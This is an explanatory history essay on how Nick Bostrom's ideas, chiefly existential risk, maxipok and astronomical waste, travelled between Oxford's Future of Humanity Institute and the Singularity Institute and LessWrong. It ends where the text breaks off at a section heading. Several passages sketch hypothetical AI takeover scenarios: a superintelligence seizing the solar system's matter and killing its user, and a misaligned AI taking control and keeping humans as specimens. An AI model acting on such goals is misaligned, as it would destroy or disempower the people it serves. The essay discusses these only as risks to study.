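# Oxford philosophical concepts in the Singularity Institute and the LessWrong community

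## The two institutes and how ideas passed between them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. The institute and LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, adopted several ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024. The two groups came to share much of their vocabulary for discussing humanity's long-term prospects. It is harder to say how far that vocabulary changed the Singularity Institute's beliefs or actions.

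Seven ideas from Bostrom and his colleagues matter most. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Astronomical waste is the value that, on some ethical views, is lost while the resources of space go unused. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protective ones come first. Anthropic reasoning corrects for the bias in evidence that arises because some situations contain no one to observe them. An information hazard is a risk from the spread of true information. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful act to happen when any one of many well-meaning agents can do it alone.

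### The Singularity Institute

The institute began as an attempt to bring about superintelligent AI. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000) defined the Singularity as the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence through technology. It proposed to reach it by building a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own design until it could decide for itself what to do next. When the institute obtained charitable status, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building such a program. The institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 state its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. As late as April 2004, the blog post *The Singularity Institute* (2004) quoted the institute describing itself as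 "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

"Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligent AI whose goals are and remain good for humanity. In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design features that he thought a benevolent AI would need. The institute launched Flare, a programming language intended for seed AI, that July and later dropped it to concentrate on Friendly AI, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a reposted encyclopedia article. In 2002 the institute published an introductory piece called "Why Work Toward the Singularity". The title suggests that it did not see superintelligence mainly as a threat, though it was already concerned with what goals a superintelligence might have.

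Michael Vassar and Luke Muehlhauser also held senior posts at the Singularity Institute while Oxford ideas were spreading. Vassar was president by 2010, and Muehlhauser ran the institute from late 2011, through its change of name.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI was a university research group whose early work had little to do with building anything. James Martin, a technology entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of the gift paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist, was one of the first to join, in January 2006, and stayed until FHI closed. His *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest account of the institute, though he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

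According to Sandberg, FHI concentrated on the ethics of human enhancement for its first few years, partly because a European Union grant paid for that work. It also studied global catastrophic risks and methods for thinking about them. Money was short, and the staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. They wrote 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. The Singularity Institute was under no such pressure and published much of its writing directly on its own website. So when the two organisations held similar views, the Oxford version was likely to be the one scholars could cite.

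AI became a central subject at FHI only around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first AI conference in January 2011, more than ten years after Yudkowsky and the Atkinses had founded an organisation devoted solely to AI. So one would expect ideas about AI to have travelled to Oxford at least as often as from it. Sandberg comes close to saying so when he credits FHI with having "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", which implies that other people were already having those discussions. His examples are the orthogonality thesis (that high intelligence can go with almost any goal) and the instrumental convergence thesis (that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources).

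### Why "Oxford" is an imprecise label

"Oxford ideas" is a convenient name for what Bostrom and his staff contributed, but several of the ideas came from elsewhere. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate at the London School of Economics from 1996 to 2000, a lectureship at Yale from 2000 to 2002, a British Academy fellowship at Oxford from 2003 to 2005, and then the directorship of FHI.

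Accounts differ on when Bostrom was at Oxford. In a magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough places him there by 2001, the year in which he says the *Philosophical Quarterly* published Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. The journal published it in 2003. Bostrom had registered a website for the argument in October 2001, which may be the source of the confusion. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, gives 2003 for both the paper and Bostrom's presence at Oxford, in line with the curriculum vitae. The curriculum vitae is more reliable, and Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* supports it. The journal's copy gives the contact details of Yale's philosophy department at the top. Oxford's research repository dates the paper to March 2002 and notes that Bostrom was at Yale when it came out. The copy on Bostrom's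 website now gives his affiliation as Oxford University, so a reader who starts there will naturally take it for an Oxford paper.

The same check is possible for all seven ideas.

| Idea | Main early publication | Bostrom's post at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reasoning | Journal papers from 1999; the book *Anthropic Bias*, 2002 | Doctoral student in London, then lecturer at Yale |
| Existential risk | "Existential Risks", 2002 | Lecturer at Yale |
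| Differential technological development | "Existential Risks", 2002 | Lecturer at Yale |
| Astronomical waste | "Astronomical Waste", 2003 | Research fellow at Oxford, before FHI |
| Singleton | "What is a Singleton?", 2006 | Director of FHI |
| Information hazards | "Information Hazards", 2011 | Director of FHI |
| Unilateralist's curse | "The Unilateralist's Curse", 2016, with Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg | Director of FHI |

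Four of the seven were in print before FHI existed, and Bostrom had published three of those before he had a post at Oxford. FHI's former staff acknowledge this on the institute's closing web page, which marks the 2002 and 2003 papers as "pre-FHI". Yet in his history, Sandberg lists existential risks, astronomical waste and differential technological development among the basic concepts "originally invented at FHI". Elsewhere in it he calls the astronomical waste paper pre-FHI and traces differential technological development to the 2002 article, so the phrase looks like loose writing rather than a claim he would defend.

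Publication dates are only a partial guide to where an idea began, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been reading the same mailing list since the 1990s.

### The mailing lists

The founders of both institutes took part in the same discussions on the Extropians list for years before either institute opened. The list was an email forum for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to radically extend human abilities and lifespans. Bostrom joined it in the 1990s. Other members included Sandberg and Robin Hanson, an economist who later became an FHI research associate. Ough writes that Yudkowsky was also a member and "often corresponded with Bostrom". Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins met on the list, and they planned the Singularity Institute after long discussions about how to approach smarter-than-human AI.

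In February 2000 a more specialised list opened, called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes its subjects as transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks. This is weak evidence that anyone on SL4 used the phrase "existential risks" in 2000, since Bostrom's paper on the subject came out two years later and the wording may well be the compiler's.

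The mailing lists are the hardest channel to assess, because they carried early-stage arguments in both directions and third parties such as Hanson took part. If a similar thought appears in a Yudkowsky essay of 2001 and a Bostrom paper of 2002, either man could have got it from the other, or both could have got it from a discussion that neither started. This uncertainty weakens both confident claims that Oxford had the ideas first and confident claims that the Singularity Institute developed them independently.

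### Advisers, workshops and Summits

Bostrom appears to have become an adviser to the Singularity Institute in about 2004, though his curriculum vitae does not list the position. His name would have been valuable to a small organisation without academic standing. But an adviser may give little advice, so the position alone is poor evidence that his ideas affected the institute's plans.

Contact in the other direction came through FHI's events. Ough writes that an FHI workshop brought together "hitherto disparate thinkers" such as Yudkowsky. He does not date it, but it may have been a workshop on existential risk that Bostrom and his colleague Rafaela Hillerbrand organised in autumn 2007, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a chronology begun by Issa Rice. Another candidate is the set of workshops around FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Sandberg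 counts Yudkowsky among the speakers. "Disparate" may be fair for the group as a whole, but it does not suit Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had corresponded for years. The Oxford events could offer Yudkowsky an academic audience, which he had mostly lacked, and they brought his thinking about AI to that audience.

The Singularity Institute ran public conferences called the Singularity Summits from 2006, and Bostrom spoke to the institute's audience at that year's Summit. In its 2011 strategic plan, the institute noted that the Summit was starting to make a profit while "reaching more people with our message". The talks probably didn't teach the institute's staff much, since they could read Bostrom's papers and write to him. The Summits probably mattered more for the wider circle of supporters and possible donors.

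GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010) shows how one outsider learned about the Singularity Institute. Readers of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, kept asking what a donation to the institute was worth. The post's writer said he knew about the subject only from a conversation with Vassar and from two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Overcoming Bias opened on 20 November 2006 as a group blog about errors in human reasoning. Sandberg lists it among FHI's outreach projects, while the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* credits Hanson with starting it and adds that FHI seems to have supported it at the beginning. An early version of the site named 21 contributors, including Bostrom, Sandberg, three others with FHI ties (Rebecca Roache, Nicholas Shackel and Guy Kahane), Hanson, Yudkowsky, and Carl Shulman, who later wrote several papers with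 Bostrom. The site eventually became Hanson's personal blog.

LessWrong followed in February 2009. Its founders seeded it with Yudkowsky's essays from Overcoming Bias and opened it to a much larger group of writers. The *Timeline* describes LessWrong as sponsored by FHI, citing the forum's FAQ and an FHI annual report, but calls FHI's direct contributions minimal. The Alignment Forum's community-written page *Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)* uses the vaguer word "affiliate" for FHI's relation to both blogs. Sandberg says only that Overcoming Bias became a "seed" for LessWrong. None of these accounts explains what the sponsorship consisted of or when it ended. It may have been little more than the use of Oxford's name, and nothing in them suggests that FHI steered what people wrote on LessWrong.

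By 2011 the forum's practical ties were with the Singularity Institute, whose plan for that year included cultivating LessWrong "and the greater rationality community" as a resource and recruiting supporters through it. Forum members had also begun to compare the two institutes as places to donate. Kaj Sotala posted a comparison of their achievements in September 2011, and in December 2013 Chris Hallquist weighed donations to MIRI against donations to FHI and two other groups.

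The blogs were probably the most important channel for spreading vocabulary. Readers of Overcoming Bias could find Bostrom's terms and Yudkowsky's on the same page, and had little reason to remember which terms were whose. This helps explain how Oxford's terms became common among people who had never read a philosophy journal. It also means that a term appearing on LessWrong is not evidence that the Singularity Institute, as an organisation, had adopted the thinking behind it.

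### Shared authors and visitors

Joint papers are easier to trace than blog posts. Bostrom lists a chapter with Yudkowsky, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", in a 2014 Cambridge handbook, though a version was circulating by 2011. Ough regards their co-authorship as the moment Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas entered academia. On that view, Oxford was again the recipient. In 2013 Bostrom, an Oxford professor, published "Why we need Friendly AI" with Muehlhauser, using a term the Singularity Institute had coined. A history that covers only Oxford terms in the institute's documents will miss such borrowings.

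Shulman was the most frequent of these co-authors. He and Bostrom wrote on evolutionary arguments about the difficulty of AI (2012) and on embryo selection (2014), and with FHI's Stuart Armstrong they modelled a race between AI developers (2013). Bostrom's publication list documents a long collaboration between the two, but it does not record who employed Shulman at the time, so it does not establish an arrangement between their institutes.

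FHI hired Armstrong in September 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, both to work on AI safety. Sandberg and the *Timeline* record these appointments without connecting either man to the Singularity Institute, so the appointments alone do not show that staff moved from one organisation to the other. Armstrong later co-wrote "Corrigibility" (2015), a paper on designing AI systems that accept correction from their operators, with Yudkowsky and two others.

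FHI also hosted a week-long MIRI mathematics workshop in November 2013 and a smaller joint workshop in July 2014, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. In May 2016, ten members of MIRI spent a week in Oxford on the problem of controlling AI, and the two organisations then jointly ran a series of talks into June.

Nearly all of this joint work dates from 2011 or later, but Bostrom had published four of the seven ideas by the end of 2003. If the Singularity Institute took those four from him early on, it must have done so through his papers, the mailing lists or private correspondence. The co-authored papers and workshops could have introduced the institute to the concepts of information hazards and the unilateralist's curse, which were published in 2011 and 2016, but came too late to have introduced it to the others.

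### Three questions for each idea

The two groups were in contact so often that evidence of contact does little to show how any particular idea passed between them. For each of the seven ideas, three further questions need answers.

The best evidence of whether the Singularity Institute held an idea before Bostrom published it is what the institute and its founder, Yudkowsky, had already written. The most important texts are *The Plan to Singularity* and *Creating Friendly AI*, which both predate Bostrom's existential risk paper of March 2002. If the idea clearly appears in those texts, the published paper was not its source, but Bostrom still could have been, because he and Yudkowsky were already in touch.

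Of the three questions, whether the institute adopted the word is the easiest to check, because a term such as "existential risk" either occurs in its documents or does not. The answer is also the easiest to overrate, since a group may adopt a new word for a view it has held for years, perhaps because the word is better or because a citation to a philosophy journal looks respectable.

Evidence that Oxford changed the Singularity Institute's plans has to come from what the institute worked on, what it published or withheld, and what it asked donors to pay for. Timing alone is not enough. The institute did change its plans when it gave up its programming language to concentrate on Friendly AI, but Yudkowsky had already set out the concern behind that change at length in 2001. To credit a change to Oxford, one would want to find the institute doing something that its earlier views did not already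 recommend, and giving Bostrom's argument as the reason.

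## Existential risk as a category

The phrase "existential risk" reached the Singularity Institute in the spring of 2001, almost a year before Bostrom's paper on the subject appeared in a journal. Most of the people involved wrote on public mailing lists, so the phrase's spread from Bostrom to the institute's founders is unusually easy to trace. It is much harder to tell whether the idea affected the institute's plans, which were then to build a superintelligent AI as quickly as possible.

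### The definition

In "Existential Risks", Bostrom described a risk by its scope (the number of people at risk), its intensity (how badly the outcome would affect each of them) and its probability (the best current estimate of how likely the outcome is). He set probability aside at first and used scope and intensity to draw a grid of six boxes. He called a risk "endurable" if the people it struck could recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it would kill them or permanently and severely reduce their chances of living the sort of life they hope for.

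| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Existential risks belong in the last box. Bostrom formally defines them as risks that threaten to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

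A terminal outcome can leave survivors, since the criterion is whether recovery is possible. Bostrom counted a lifetime in prison as terminal for one person and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people, and he extended the same reasoning to humanity. A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable, though he stressed that "endurable" did not mean acceptable. Still, he wrote that even the worst catastrophes of the past were, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples" on the great sea of life. Beard and Torres's history of existential risk studies, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, takes its title from that remark.

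The probabilities in Bostrom's scheme are subjective. At the time of the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still called the test the first man-made existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time. Subjective probabilities let him list technologies not yet built, including superintelligent AI, alongside nuclear weapons.

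Bostrom gave existential risks their own category because, he argued, the usual ways of handling danger fail against them. People learned to live with epidemics, earthquakes and wars by trial and error, but no one can learn that way from a disaster that ends or cripples the species.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, whose names echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the definitions depend on posthumanity, by which he meant a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.

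| Class | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Nuclear war, an engineered virus, an asteroid |
| Crunch | Humans survive but can never reach posthumanity | Exhausted resources, a world government that halts technological progress |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a very narrow form compared with what was possible and desirable | One computer-emulated mind taking over, a repressive global regime |
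| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses nearly everything we value | Evolution that selects against valued activities, conquest by aliens |

Badly programmed superintelligence appears in two of the classes. It is fourth of the eleven bangs, which Bostrom ranked roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. It comes after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and just before an engineered virus. Bostrom offered the ranking tentatively, as a basis for discussion. A badly programmed superintelligence is a shriek if it takes over and carries out its faulty goals without wiping out intelligent life. One that worked as intended could also be a shriek, if a small group controlled it and set its goals in the group's own interest. Bostrom gave very little credence to the scenario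 familiar from films, a conventional war between people and robots of about human ability.

Bostrom's example of the AI bang is a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. Bostrom described the error as raising a subgoal to the status of a "supergoal", and he referred readers to Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI 0.9", a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, for more analysis. The finished version has the same scenario, with the Riemann hypothesis as the problem, and uses the terms "subgoal" and "supergoal" throughout its account of how an AI's goals should work. The scenario may be older than either text, but Bostrom was relying on the Singularity Institute's own work for the entry in his catalogue that mattered most to the institute.

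### The 25% estimate and maxipok

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time frame. The figure was a personal judgement based on his survey of particular dangers and some indirect arguments about what observers should expect to see. He did not rely heavily on the figure, writing that even a probability of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much was at stake.

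Other writers reached similar or higher figures. Bostrom (2009) compared his own paper with three books. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of humanity failing to survive the next five centuries at 30%. The astronomer Martin Rees thought the odds of surviving the twenty-first century were no better than even, and the legal scholar Richard Posner called the risk "significant" without giving a number. This agreement is weak evidence because the estimates cover different periods and, as Bostrom had pointed out in 2006, people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it.

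From the size of the harm Bostrom derived a rule of thumb that he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He meant it for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, and he presented it as a first suggestion that other moral aims could override. (His fuller argument for giving the far future so much weight came a year later, in the paper on astronomical waste.)

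Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule that one should choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. No action can rule out human extinction. For example, a collapse of the vacuum that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth at any moment and destroy it. Every action therefore has extinction as its worst case, and maximin can rank actions only by how pleasant they would make the short time before the end. He concluded that under maximin everyone should start partying. Maxipok ranks actions by how much they change the probability of disaster, so it still gives guidance when the risk can't be brought to zero. It doesn't consider how good the future would be if disaster were avoided, and recent critics have focused on this omission.

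### How the phrase reached the Singularity Institute

Bostrom presented an early version of the paper at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, in Palo Alto on 20–22 April 2001. *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), FHI's notice of the talk, gives its subtitle as "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong".

Eight days after the gathering ended, Yudkowsky used the term in an argument on the Extropians list. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky (2001) referred to "planetary risks", explained that Bostrom called them "existential", and asked Bostrom whether the paper was out yet. He used Bostrom's word for the rest of the message. On 12 May Bostrom told the list that he had "a presentable version" and linked to it.

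*Creating Friendly AI*, dated 15 June 2001, opens its chapter on policy by calling AI an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. Yudkowsky quoted the definition in full, classed most forms of unfriendly AI as bangs, and noted that badly programmed superintelligence was fourth on Bostrom's list of eleven. The surviving copy, which MIRI typeset again after changing its name, cites Bostrom's paper as a 2002 publication, so someone has updated at least the reference. The passage itself probably dates from 2001, because Yudkowsky had been using the term since April of that year, and his post of 30 April links to the part of the draft where the quotation now appears.

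If the passage is original, each man was citing the other's unfinished work in the same few weeks. In that case, *Creating Friendly AI* is not enough by itself to establish what the Singularity Institute thought about existential risk before Bostrom, even though it predates the journal version of his paper. Establishing that requires going back to sources from 2000.

In the paper's acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Brian Atkins, the institute's other leading founder, for comments, along with Hanson, Leslie and about a dozen others. In *Re: Top 10 ways the world will end*, a message of 25 February 2002, Atkins (2002) recommended the paper as "one of the more definitive works in this area" and signed with the Singularity Institute's name and web address. The message is good evidence that Atkins admired the paper, though he had helped to improve it and was hardly a neutral judge. It is much weaker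 evidence about the institute's policy, since people commonly put their employer's name under every email they send.

### The 2006 Summit and *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Bostrom explained the category to the Singularity Institute's audience at the 2006 Singularity Summit, in a talk published as IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). He kept the definition from the paper but enlarged the grid to include a wider class of "global catastrophic risks", of which existential risks were the most extreme. Superintelligence moved from fourth to second among the bangs, behind nanotechnological weapons. This may be partly because he was now asking which dangers would rank high if an existential disaster happened, and he doubted that the nuclear arsenals of the day could cause one. He also described the published estimates of total risk, including his own 25%, as to some extent "grabbed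 from a hat".

Near the end of the talk he listed possible measures, including pandemic surveillance, asteroid mapping and Friendly AI research, without claiming that they were the best options. Even so, the Singularity Institute's audience had heard an Oxford philosopher place the institute's project alongside recognised kinds of public protection. This gave the institute a standing it could not easily have given itself.

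In the same year Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) announced the drafts on 4 June to several mailing lists, including one for the institute's volunteers. One chapter applied the psychology of human error to judgements about global risks. The other dealt with AI. He called it "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked that links to *Creating Friendly AI* point to it in future. The AI chapter begins by warning that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it (Yudkowsky, 2006).

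From then on, a newcomer who asked what Friendly AI was would be sent to a chapter in a book about catastrophes. Only two years earlier, the institute had described itself as devoted solely to creating the Singularity. In 2010, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which machines keep making themselves smarter. The title uses "catastrophic" rather than Bostrom's "existential".

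### Whether the category changed the institute's plans

The institute's language changed greatly between 2004 and 2010, and Bostrom's category clearly contributed to that change. This doesn't establish that the category also caused the underlying change of mind. Yudkowsky wrote several essays in 2008 about how his views had developed, and readers can check parts of these against his posts from the period they describe.

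According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, one of these essays, until about 2000 Yudkowsky wanted any superintelligence, built by any method, as fast as possible. He assumed that progress towards superintelligence was purely good. He accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but thought that if people survived long enough to create a superintelligence, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. So he already had the idea of a technology that could destroy humanity, but did not believe that AI was one.

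Yudkowsky began to give up that assumption before Bostrom's talk. In October 2000, in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, he mentioned a section on Friendly AI, not yet published, that he wanted to hold up even if an AI's intelligence rose very rapidly. He put a first version online in January 2001. By June he was writing that failure in Friendly AI had "arbitrarily large" negative consequences and that the future of humanity was at stake. Bostrom may have influenced this wording, but Yudkowsky had been working on Friendly AI for at least six months when Bostrom spoke in Palo Alto.

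Yudkowsky still wanted to move quickly after he accepted the danger. In the 2008 essay, he is scathing about how he discarded the assumption on which his whole strategy rested, gave up one plan for an open-source AI project, and otherwise kept going as before. His post of 30 April 2001 supports this account, because he used Bostrom's new term in it to argue for haste. He was answering a list member who wanted to hold AI back until people were ready and who cited Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called for giving up certain dangerous technologies altogether. Yudkowsky replied that no one could eliminate existential risk and that the aim should be to minimise it. He argued that someone who can't tolerate any such risk will prefer a 1% chance of complete safety and a 99% chance of a 60% risk to the certainty of a 20% risk. The first option carries an overall risk of 59.4%, nearly three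 times that of the second.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion depends on figures he chose for illustration. He considered slowing down dangerous because he believed a delay would allow rogue groups to develop AI or nanotechnology in secret. He repeated the argument in *Creating Friendly AI* with different numbers. In *Re: life extension advocacy plans*, written in July, Yudkowsky (2001) argued more generally that some risks are necessary because taking them reduces others.

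Bostrom's paper would not have dissuaded Yudkowsky from trying to build superintelligence quickly, because it recommended developing superintelligence early to help with other dangers. In 2001 and 2002, someone could accept the whole category of existential risk, rank AI high on the list, and still conclude that the Singularity Institute should hurry.

Yudkowsky dates his real break to late 2002, when he concluded that his 1997 proposals, as far as they were coherent at all, would have killed everyone. Until then he had compared himself with rival projects and reasoned that the most careful team ought to go first. He now saw that the most careful team could still be wrong, and that being more careful than its rivals would not protect it from the consequences. He decided that the only safe course was to admit that he did not know how to build such a machine and to refuse to start until he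 did. He credits this realisation to a new understanding of optimisation, the process by which a system searches for ways to achieve a goal. Bostrom and the category of existential risk play no part in his explanation.

Yudkowsky wrote this account six years after the event, using his own mistakes to teach a lesson about rationality, and he may well have left out influences that did not fit the lesson. The account was not a late invention, though, because in December 2004 he was already referring to his earlier error about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2004).

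The term probably did not cause Yudkowsky's turn from hastening AI to guarding against it, because he was working on Friendly AI before he adopted the term and did not decide to stop hastening AI until about eighteen months afterwards. The category probably changed the form of his argument. Once AI, nanotechnology and nuclear war were all existential risks, he could compare them on one scale and present Friendly AI as the way to lower the total risk. He could also explain the institute's work to people who had no interest in the Singularity but already worried about nuclear war or pandemics. This helped the institute, which was small and needed donors and academic contacts, and it continued to help after he had dropped the case for haste.

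### Extinction and lost potential

The category combines two different things, the end of intelligent life and the loss of its potential, which has long been a difficulty. In ordinary speech "existential" suggests a threat to existence, so many people will take an existential risk to be a risk of extinction. Under Bostrom's definition, a world of healthy, contented people who never advanced beyond present technology would also be an existential disaster, which he classed as a "crunch" and called "technological arrest". Many people would not regard that as a disaster, let alone group it with nuclear annihilation.

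The definition can also be narrower than the ordinary meaning. It refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than human beings, so human extinction might not count if machines replaced humanity and realised all its worthwhile potential.

Bostrom saw part of the problem when he wrote that nobody can tell which outcomes are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. In his example, if a desirable future must include most of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of those people would have died first. He declined to settle whether that view of the future was right.

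The best reply is that a category limited to extinction would miss outcomes that are about as bad. MacAskill and Assadi, who are critics of maxipok, describe one in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026): a misaligned AI takes control, makes the future almost worthless, and keeps some humans alive much as people conserve giant pandas. Humanity would survive, but few people would say it had escaped disaster, and the broad definition rightly includes this case. The ambiguity may also matter less for AI than it seems to, because people would have reason not to switch the machine on whether its design would kill everyone or keep a few people as specimens.

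The reply does not help with technological arrest, where the disagreement is over whether humanity ought to become posthuman. Bostrom's definition assumes that it should. Transhumanists on the Extropians list and the founders of the Singularity Institute would have found that assumption natural. Other readers may accept the term as a warning about extinction without noticing that it also commits them to a view about what humanity should become.

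### The case against maxipok

William MacAskill and his co-author Assadi published their criticism of maxipok in January 2026 through Forethought, a research organisation. MacAskill is a philosopher known for arguing that people should give great weight to the long-term future, and he and Assadi both accept that it matters enormously. They object that maxipok makes people consider only drastic losses, when less drastic changes might also last for ever and be easier to influence.

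In their main example, advanced biological weapons have created a 1% chance that terrorists will kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Maxipok favours the world government because it raises the chance of avoiding disaster. Yet if a free future is worth 100 units and bioterrorism is the only threat, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95.

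MacAskill and Assadi generalise this by splitting the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does nothing useful, and K the expected value of the future if catastrophe is avoided. Let P′ and K′ be the same quantities if one takes the action. The change in expected value is then

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

The first term is the action's "existential impact" and the second its "trajectory impact". In the example these are +1 and −5, but only the existential impact counts under maxipok.

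Ignoring the second term would do little harm if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or about as good as a future can be, and no one could create a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that likely outcomes divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. He has also suggested that they might divide this way because many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course.

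MacAskill and Assadi doubt that such convergence is likely. A dictator with permanent control of the world might never learn what is morally valuable, or might learn it and not care, and the resulting society could fall almost anywhere between terrible and excellent. If there is an upper limit to how good a future can be, many different futures might come close to it. They reject this as a general defence too, partly because different groups may divide the resources of space between them and use their shares very differently. Small improvements made today could still fade over time. They answer that the coming century may permanently fix certain values and institutions, especially if people hand control to advanced AI.

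Some readers defended the older view in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the companion post *Against Maxipok*. One commenter suggested that most permanent arrangements that lead away from the best futures would leave the world less than a tenth as good as it could have been. These would be existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition, so preventing them would already fall under maxipok. Another complaint was that *Against Maxipok* had replaced Bostrom's rule with a more precise one of its own, which holds that in the decisions that matter most, any action close to the best overall will also be close to the best at reducing existential risk.

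The first reply may be right about most cases, but it does not address the world government example, where the permanent loss is only 5%. The second is partly convincing, because Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can survive a counterexample. Failure in the most important decisions would be a more serious problem, and MacAskill and Assadi believe maxipok does fail for choices that permanently shape the future. Their case seems strong against treating maxipok as a complete guide. It is much weaker as a reason to worry less about extinction, and they say that reducing existential risk remains important.

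The Singularity Institute had less reason than most to notice this weakness in maxipok. In 2001 Yudkowsky had described both success and failure in Friendly AI as having unlimited consequences, which left little room for a moderately good future. Maxipok would have seemed almost obvious to anyone who already saw AI that way.

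## The astronomical waste argument

Bostrom's maxipok rule puts avoiding existential disaster ahead of nearly every other aim. He published his main argument for that priority a year after proposing the rule. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses while the resources of space go unused. He concluded in favor of developing technology safely, though he began with a case for developing it as fast as possible. This conclusion bore directly on the Singularity Institute because Yudkowsky had argued for speed on the ground that 150,000 people die every day.

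### The lives lost to delay

Stars burn fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. Bostrom estimated how many such lives humanity forgoes by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

In his main estimate, Bostrom supposed that computers could run human minds. He took the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars, and he cited an estimate that a planet-sized computer, built with molecular nanotechnology and powered by one star, could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could therefore support about 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster about 10³⁸. If a life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

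Some readers will doubt that a simulated person is a person, so Bostrom added a figure for biological humans only. With ten billion people living around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives. He also mentioned a far higher estimate by Ćirković, at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, based on the rate at which entropy increases. Bostrom thought it unsuitable as a lower bound because it assumed that a civilisation could make productive use of everything lost to that increase, which no known technology comes close to doing.

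The exact numbers did not matter to Bostrom as long as they were huge. Even on the lowest estimate, bringing space settlement forward by one second would add more than ten trillion lives, a benefit that hardly any other charitable work could match.

### Why safety outweighs speed

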